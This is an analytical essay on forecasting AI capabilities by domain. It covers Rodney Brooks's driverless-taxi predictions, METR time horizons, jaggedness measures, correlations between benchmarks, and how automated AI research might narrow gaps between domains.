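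Brooks expected driverless taxis to use marked stops, like bus stops, and to spread to half of the country's biggest cities before any of them had door-to-door service. Waymo never relied on marked stops, and it offered nearly door-to-door service in San Francisco when it was operating in only three cities. Unless Brooks's objections to that service hold up, he predicted these two developments in the wrong order.

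### Does a taxi with remote staff count?

In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like" the one he had said would not arrive before 2032. He did not mark the forecast wrong, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

Brooks describes several kinds of human help. Passengers can call customer agents from inside the car. Other staff can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic light, or to turn left when it keeps trying to turn right. Gig workers from an app called Honk close doors that passengers leave open. The companies don't publish how often remote staff step in. Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles.

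During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited at intersections and blocked traffic. Human taxi drivers would not have depended on the same remote staff. Brooks also argues that paying remote staff reduces the savings from removing the driver, which affects how quickly the service can spread.

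Whether this makes the forecast correct depends on what "driverless" meant in 2018. Brooks says it meant that a car would drive itself with no further human control, and that a car needing remote help falls short of Level 4. But a Level 4 car only has to be able to reach a safe stop by itself, so it can still qualify if it takes remote advice. The table in Brooks's 2018 post doesn't mention remote staff. He ruled out remote operation a year later, in his first annual review.

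In mid-2026 he relaxed this rule for the 50-city forecast and agreed to count services with remote staff, but not cars with a safety driver in the front. He did not relax it for the 2032 forecast, where it would count against him. If he did, his only remaining defence would be the choice of stops.

That defence has some merit. The 2018 post set the standard as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do, and a human driver will usually go a few metres further if asked. Brooks, who took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, complains that the car chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. So "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off, taken literally, has not arrived. But most people would say that a taxi that takes them from near their home to near their destination, anywhere in San Francisco, is much closer to the forecast than to a bus with marked stops, and on that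 reading the date Brooks predicted was eight years too late.

### Why "no earlier than" is hard to score

A forecaster who writes "no earlier than 2032" means that arrival by the end of 2031 is unlikely, but doesn't specify how unlikely. One forecaster might write it when they see a 1% chance of earlier arrival, and another when they see a 30% chance. If the service arrives in 2024, the forecaster who thought 1% has made a serious mistake, while the one who thought 30% has had fairly ordinary bad luck. The date alone doesn't show which of them Brooks resembles.

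The "no earlier than" format also rewards caution. A forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record today, but the forecasts would be useless. Brooks has partly dealt with this by using a separate colour for forecasts that were technically correct but look too optimistic years later. He gave that colour to his forecast that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would appear no earlier than 2021. Nobody was building such lanes, and in 2022 he asked whether he deserved any credit for saying they would not appear.

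A forecast with both an earliest and a latest date is easier to test. Brooks predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but no earlier than 2027. An earlier or later ban would prove him wrong, and he already thinks the 2031 date is in serious danger of being missed. The forecast would still need a probability before anyone could compare him with another forecaster who chose the same years.

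### How many separate tests were there?

The record favours forecasts split by condition, but the comparison isn't fair. Musk and the car makers had investors to impress, and Brooks notes that Musk's predictions raised Tesla's share price. Brooks set out to counter hype, so he might have beaten them with a single date too. Splitting a forecast has a clearer benefit, which is that people can see which parts were wrong. Urmson's talk was right about weather and wrong about freeways, and nobody could have learned that from a promise of "self-driving cars by 2020".

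Urmson's ranking and the 2014 survey were both wrong about freeways, but a single event, Waymo's late start there, refuted both. If Waymo had been bolder, or a rival had started with freeways, both forecasts might have looked much better. Waymo also accounts for most of the other arrivals, so the whole history amounts to perhaps three or four independent outcomes in one technology, too few to say how often experts get such an order right.

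## How uneven is AI across domains today?

The best AI models of late 2026 can do research mathematics but can't reliably load a dishwasher. Researchers measure this unevenness mainly by comparing the length of the tasks that AI can complete in each domain, or by comparing AI's scores with the range of human scores. The gap between strong and weak domains, in percentage points, has narrowed on most recent tests, but it has held steady or grown by other reasonable measures.

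### Time horizons by domain

A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the system usually finishes several times faster than the person, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works.

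In July 2025 METR extended the measure to other kinds of task, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. Its model can be written as

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's horizon, and c is the chance of guessing the answer, which is zero unless the test is multiple choice. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a 100-minute horizon would have a 77% chance of completing a 25-minute task and a 35% chance of completing a 200-minute one.

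METR applied the model to published scores on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The results describe the AI systems of early 2025. Some are rough because, where a benchmark gave only one overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score.

| Domain | 50% horizon, early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths, science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
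| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Not comparable (METR used time between failures) | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not measured |

AI systems may have been weak at computer use partly because they clicked in the wrong places. OSWorld, a benchmark in which AI operates a computer from images of its screen, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But systems also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page as text, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

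Video has no meaningful time horizon because the length of a video hardly affects how hard the questions are. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that number is a poor measure of the model's ability. The time horizon works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, so it can't put every domain on one scale.

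### How far apart are two domains in time?

When two domains grow at the same rate, the weaker one reaches any given horizon later than the stronger one by

lag = D × log₂(h₁ / h₂)

The lag between two domains is D × log₂(h₁/h₂), where D is the doubling time and h₁ and h₂ are the domains' horizons on the same day. If the horizon for software is 50 times the horizon for computer use, computer use is about 5.6 doublings behind, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. A 40-fold gap gives 21 months and a 100-fold gap gives 27, so METR's summary that computer use was about two years behind doesn't depend much on the exact ratio. It depends more on the doubling time, since at six months per doubling a 50-fold gap would be a lag of almost three years.

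If both horizons grow at the same rate, this lag stays constant while the difference in hours grows. For example, a horizon of 100 minutes and a computer-use horizon of 2 minutes would grow to about 107 hours and 2 hours after six doublings in two years. Computer use would still be two years behind, but the difference would have grown from under two hours to more than a hundred.

Driving, by contrast, will fall further behind software tasks every year if both trends continue. At 0.6 doublings a year, Tesla's driving software needs ten years for the six doublings that AI achieves on software tasks in two.

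Time horizons are less certain than their growth rates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's software data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months, which is small compared with a lag of two years.

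A more serious problem is that doublings may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that software tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For a system with a two-minute horizon, almost four of the 5.6 doublings it has to make fall within this easier range. If the same is true of computer use, it was less than two years behind software in early 2025.

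### Software and computer use in 2026

Software horizons have since grown from under two hours to about a working week. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cited METR estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

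METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a work week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend. A horizon of 100 minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would have reached 38 hours by September 2026, when Astra was new.

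The 2026 evidence for computer use is a benchmark score rather than a time horizon. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, according to a benchmark guide from the vendor Atlas Cloud. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, but the two scores can't be compared because the benchmarks are different. Converting 72.6% into a horizon would also require knowing how long the tasks take people. If the software horizon is still 50 times as long as the computer-use horizon, a 40-hour software horizon implies about 48 minutes for computer use. That estimate assumes that the two horizons have grown equally fast since early 2025, which a new measurement would need to test.

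AI is also uneven within each domain. GPT-5 had a software horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Saying that it could do half of all two-hour tasks, or each two-hour task half the time, doesn't accurately describe its abilities. A company would have thought either that software had been automated or that GPT-5 was useless to it, depending on whether its work fell in the first third or the second.

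### The jaggedness index

Time horizons compare AI with itself in different domains. The *jaggedness index* compares its profile with a human one. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed it in January 2026 (Morris, Altman and colleagues, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*). For each task i, they calculate how many standard deviations the model scores above or below the human average:

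zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the human average and σᵢ is the standard deviation of human scores. They then clip z to lie between −C and C, with C set to 3, for example, so that one vastly superhuman result can't dominate. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values across all N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

An index of zero means the model is equally far above or below people at everything. A uniformly terrible model would also score zero, so the index measures only unevenness.

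Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
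| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The index fell by 0.6 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the maths. But with only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores, and a third task could reverse the result. If both models had also taken a test of folding laundry and scored the minimum of −3, the index would have risen from 2.05 to 2.19, because the gap between maths and laundry would have widened by more than the improvement on puzzles could offset.

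The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from students who enter mathematics competitions. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in maths, and the index would fall from 2.01 to 1.27.

Test ceilings can also make a model's abilities look more even than they are. The maximum AIME score, 15, is a z-score of 2.50, and the maximum ARC-AGI-1 score, 100%, is a z-score of 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would have an index of 0.47, whatever else it could do. AIME also can't distinguish a model that does well in competitions from one that can do research. In 2026 OpenAI published AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but that work would not affect the index.

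### Easy questions with unreliable answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy and, among other contrasts, compares this test with the Navier–Stokes result. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

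The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure.

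Some of this drop is expected because 16 tries give a model more chances to fail than one. If Astra's errors were scattered at random, a 97.8% success rate would give it about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. Its actual rate is much higher, at 92.4%, because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. A forecaster's threshold therefore has to specify consistency. All five models would pass a 95% threshold on single tries, but none would pass it on consistency.

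About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. The models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning time barely helped. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on maths and symbol tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision.

People have nearly the opposite profile. On the larger set of questions the test was built from, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on maths (76%), while models ranged from 98% on maths to 83% on vision. On the questions in the final test, an individual person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models on a single try. Nobody asked a person to answer the same question and its variants 16 times, so there is no human consistency score to compare with the models'.

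Vision is too broad to be one domain. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21 abilities. The models it covers scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting, while the best score on visual reasoning was 50.0%. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities, but Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max did better at perceiving colour. Models already beat people on other visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly answered 71.3% of questions about which objects lie within a certain distance, and GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of that lead is only a rough estimate.

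### Robots can walk but not do laundry

Differences are even larger in physical tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested nine language models on controlling a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene.

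Every model walked the robot to its destination on every attempt, and most could usually play a melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at the laundry got a single item into the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing the piano, using the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and failed every time at the laundry.

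Such results also depend on the software between the language model and the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

Tests on physical robots show quick progress from a low level. The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, allowing 30 attempts at each task. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

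On another benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the best model would finish nine in ten a year from now if progress continued at its pace since September, but only about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years. Three months of fast progress is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts this far apart.

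### Benchmarks favour work that is easy to score

Most of the measurements above come from tasks that a computer can score, which probably makes AI look better and more even across domains than it is. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and that developers can therefore improve models on them through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes years to judge. Benchmark builders may also choose domains where they expect progress soon.

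METR's nine benchmarks probably understate how uneven AI is across domains, mainly because of the work they leave out. They cover hardly any of the main skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects that time horizons across all economically valuable work would range over several orders of magnitude, far more than the 40-fold to 100-fold gap it found.

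Recent tests of less tidy work support this. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step forward, but only "on verifiable tasks".

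*Humanity's First Exam* has the opposite bias. It includes only questions that at least one model got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Comparing its results with those from a benchmark that developers have trained for would exaggerate the difference between the two domains.

### Is the gap narrowing?

*Humanity's First Exam* is useful for studying change because successive models from the same company answered identical questions. The table shows their consistency scores in maths and vision.

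| Older and newer model | Maths | Vision | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.5%, 98.3% | 73.9%, 90.2% | 18.6, then 8.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol | 93.3%, 96.0% | 67.9%, 81.7% | 25.4, then 14.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 70.8%, 83.3% | 30.5%, 62.4% | 40.3, then 20.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | 87.0%, 97.5% | 66.7%, 69.9% | 20.3, then 27.6 |

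The gap roughly halved for three of the four pairs. It widened for Google's pair, because Carbon gained ten points in maths and only three in vision.

Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since a model that scores 92.5% in maths has little room to improve. Comparing failure rates avoids this, and by that measure the gap between vision and maths grew for the Astra models. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.5 times as often in vision as in maths, and GPT-6.2 Astra failed 5.8 times as often. The second ratio is very uncertain because GPT-6.2 Astra's failures in maths amount to less than one of the 40 groups of questions. For the two Claude models, the ratio hardly changed, from 2.4 to 2.3.

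Robot control also seems to be catching up. The success rate on XDOF's tasks doubled in two months, and Playground found that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic control robots considerably better than their coding scores would predict. No comparable trend exists for work that depends on judgement, where METR's longer, more open-ended tests are new.

The lag is the most useful of these measures for forecasting dates because it is already measured in months. METR's 2025 trends imply a constant lag of about two years for computer use and a growing one for Tesla's driving software. Recent results suggest that the lag for robots is shrinking, but only if the pace since September lasts.

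## Does progress in one domain predict progress in the others?

AI models' scores on text-based tests mostly rise together, so progress on one test predicts progress on the others fairly well. There is much less evidence that it predicts progress in manual work, work that only experts can judge, or work in which a rare mistake does serious damage.

How much a forecast by domain adds to a single date depends on this. Suppose one underlying ability drives performance everywhere. Let g be the level of that ability, growing by s units a year, and let b_d be the level that domain d requires. The capability arrives in domain d when g reaches b_d, so the gap between domains d and e is

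T_d − T_e = (b_d − b_e) / s

The forecaster then needs only one uncertain curve, for g, and a fixed lag for each domain. If AI mastered accounts two years earlier than she forecast, she would expect it to master scans and plumbing early too. But if each domain depends on a separate ability, she needs a separate curve for each, and early success with accounts is no reason to change the date for plumbing.

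### One score for every benchmark

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on the idea of a single ability. It combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late-2025 study using the index's 39 benchmarks, reports that one number per model predicts its scores well. It would predict them badly if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities.

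The study also applied principal component analysis to the scores. In this technique, the *first component* is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and the second is the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left. The first component would capture 100% of the variation if all the benchmarks separated the models in the same way, but little more than a twelfth if there were a dozen unrelated benchmarks.

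Epoch's first component captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight, and the weights were similar, so it is close to a plain average. The second component was barely larger than one would expect from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and acting as office agents but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

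Other researchers have found a larger first component than Epoch did. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that it captured 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, though up to three components were larger than chance would produce. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% from twelve benchmarks. Epoch's share may be lower partly because its data include vision, computer use and games. Zhu's main analysis excludes the only benchmark with images because too few models had taken it. These higher figures therefore come mostly from text, and vision is one of the domains where models are weakest.

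### Newer models are better at everything

A model from 2026 beats a model from 2023 at nearly everything, so benchmark scores in different domains rise together whether or not the skills are related. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, shoe size barely predicts vocabulary.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

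Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each score the value expected for the model's release date. The leading factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 model configurations, the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. A common factor probably remains after the adjustment, but its size is uncertain.

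Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation in scores. A version with three factors explained 81%, but with some statistical methods the extra factors made the predictions worse. So a forecaster who knows a model's average score can predict its score on another test of this kind rather well, although the prediction was easier here because the other eleven benchmarks included similar work tests.

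The common factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by period and found that the first component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models trained for step-by-step reasoning appeared. In tests of human intelligence, it is typically 40% to 60%. But the last period contains only four models, too few to establish a decline.

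### Two explanations for a common factor

Epoch describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together and look much the same. In a "deep" world, one ability governs tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

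In the deep world, a domain that nobody works on still improves after its usual lag, while in the contingent world it stays where it is until somebody pays for the training. Epoch counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data more persuasive. A new benchmark of something models have never been trained on would be a good test, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

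Forecasters should expect arrival dates in different domains to be somewhat correlated, because some events affect every domain. If investors withdrew, for example, work on all of them would slow at once, and every capability would arrive late. A correlation between the dates therefore doesn't by itself show that progress in every domain depends on one underlying ability.

### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

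Benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range by asking experienced workers to rate AI's answers to tasks from their own fields. The tasks came from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, limited to those where GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. This gave about 12,000 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models, from a pool of 41, attempted each example. Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, and a rating of 7 or above meant the answer was usable without edits.

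The title describes two ways in which AI might improve. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow band of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gradually gets better at many tasks at once. The ratings fit a rising tide. Workers accepted 60% of answers without edits, and the success rate fell only 6.6 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. The corresponding slope on METR's software tasks is four times as steep. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and by broadly similar amounts in most of the 22 job families.

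Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The best models gained 8 to 10 points a year. If every family improved at that pace, the lowest-scoring family would reach any given success rate about two to two and a half years after the highest-scoring one. Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% would delay the date for a single family by about as long, so for written tasks the choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of domain.

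The study's format probably made the job families look more alike than they are. Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks, put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. A lawyer who has to find the relevant documents and question a reluctant client has a harder task than the models did.

### Why some domains arrive late

At least four differences between domains could make capabilities arrive much later in some domains than in others. The first is how easily a computer can check an answer. Automatic scoring makes models easier to train, so they should be able to write proofs and programs before they can do work that experts have to judge.

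Mathematics and AI research offer a fairly clean comparison. AI has made computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, but *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" papers that leading AI agents wrote about AI research. Both kinds of research are done on a computer and have large published literatures, so neither physical work nor a shortage of text explains the difference. Different standards may explain some of it, since reviewers can reject a paper for being dull but a correct proof counts regardless.

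The worker ratings fit this explanation less well. Computer and mathematical tasks had a success rate of 55.6%, below the 63.9% for office and administrative support. The computing tasks were longer, averaging 20 hours compared with three, but given how success fell with task length across the study, this accounts for only about five points of the eight-point gap. The format may account for the rest, since models could not work with files or software and so could not test their code.

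A second cause is training data. Capabilities should arrive earlier in domains with a large record of human work, and a developer should be able to shorten a lag by collecting more data. The web contains a lot of code but few recordings of people clicking through programs, which fits METR's finding that computer use was about two years behind software. On the second component in Epoch's analysis, Claude models were better at computer use than their general capability would suggest, while GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Since the lag differed between the two companies, it evidently depends partly on what a developer trains for, although Epoch's analysis can't separate the effect of data from that of other training choices.

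If the need for physical interaction delays AI progress, AI should be able to do a trade's paperwork before its manual work. A robot's attempts take real time and can break things, while a language model can make thousands of written attempts in parallel. In the worker study, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate on written tasks of all 22 job families. Yet language models controlling a simulated robot could not get one item of laundry into a washing machine. A lack of trade knowledge doesn't explain that failure. But robots also have less training data than language models, so this contrast can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of physical interaction.

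The reliability a domain requires is the easiest cause to isolate, because most other things stayed constant in the history of driverless cars. The same company used similar cars and sensors on city streets and freeways. Freeway driving came before city driving when a human was ready to take over, but after it when the car had to handle every rare event itself.

Each percentage point of reliability also takes longer to gain as success rates approach 100%. Mertens and colleagues model success with a logistic curve, so steady progress multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each year. Going from 90% to 99% takes almost 1.8 times as long as going from 70% to 90%, because it multiplies the odds by 11 rather than 3.9. They project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030, and near-perfect work of average quality by about 2035. They regard this as a fast scenario because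 it assumes that recent progress continues. A firm that can tolerate one bad draft in ten might therefore automate a task years before a firm that can tolerate only one in a hundred.

### Could automated AI research close the gaps?

The strongest argument for a single date is that AI research could speed up progress in every other domain. Once AI can do that research, it could work on its own weaknesses in vision, judgement and robotics. Capabilities that now look decades apart would then arrive close together, even if they are delayed for different reasons. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in one year (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

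AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how automating coding could lead to automating AI research. First, AI replaces a company's programmers, so the company can implement experiments faster. It soon runs short of computing power for those experiments, so further improvements in coding matter less. The next step depends on *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. When AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI can do all the research without people. If taste then improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no extra computing power. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computers.

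In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three years, leaving a 40% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

The group became much more confident in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is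 dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

METR's estimate is stronger evidence that progress has sped up than that the gaps between domains are shrinking. It concerns "well-specified tasks", and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Because the index reduces each model to one number, it can't show whether weak domains are catching up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most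 of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Less than three months before this result, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecasters might have been too cautious then, or they might now be putting too much weight on one report.

AI research combines several domains. Computers can check whether code runs, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. METR noted in 2025 that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills to arrive. It had measured too few of the domains where AI is weak to know whether AI would catch up or stagnate in them. If research taste is one of the late skills, the automation of AI research, which was expected to close the gaps between domains, will also come late.

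### Work that research cannot speed up

Some delays have little to do with the speed of AI research. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Robots also have to be built in factories, and operators have to collect data from real homes and roads in real time.

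Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these delays as permanent. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing and whether regulators could work differently. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their main claim is that people and organisations will set the pace at which AI changes society. This bears more on when AI products become reliable and widely used than on when AI passes a laboratory test. Their evidence about rejected research papers is the part that challenges the argument for a rapid catch-up in ability.

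The AI Futures Project partly agrees. Lifland wrote in 2025 that automating hardware research, manufacturing and the wider economy has longer lead times than automating software research, although a year might be enough to make a substantial difference. The group's forecast of AI that outperforms top experts covers only cognitive tasks. The two sides could agree that AI will become able to prepare accounts and draft contracts at about the same time, but disagree about when it will be able to do plumbing.

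Their disagreement comes down to how much of each gap research can shorten. Suppose a gap consists of R years of research and W years of trials, data collection and construction that keep their own pace. If research becomes m times faster, the new gap is

gap = W + R / m

As m grows, the gap approaches W. In the invented example from the first section, scans arrive four years after accounts, and plumbing arrives 13 years after accounts. Suppose W is two years for scans and eight for plumbing, and research becomes ten times faster as soon as accounts arrive.

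| Assumption | Scans after accounts | Plumbing after accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 4 years | 13 years |
| One shared ability, growing twice as fast | 2 years | 6.5 years |
| Research ten times faster, no fixed delays | 5 months | 16 months |
| Research ten times faster, with fixed delays | 2.2 years | 8.5 years |

If the abilities were separate, the gaps between their arrival dates would not be stable. A company that moved its money from medical imaging to robots could make plumbing arrive sooner and scan reading arrive later. In the other cases, plumbing still comes last, so we would have to compare the length of the gaps, rather than the order of arrival, to tell which assumption was right.

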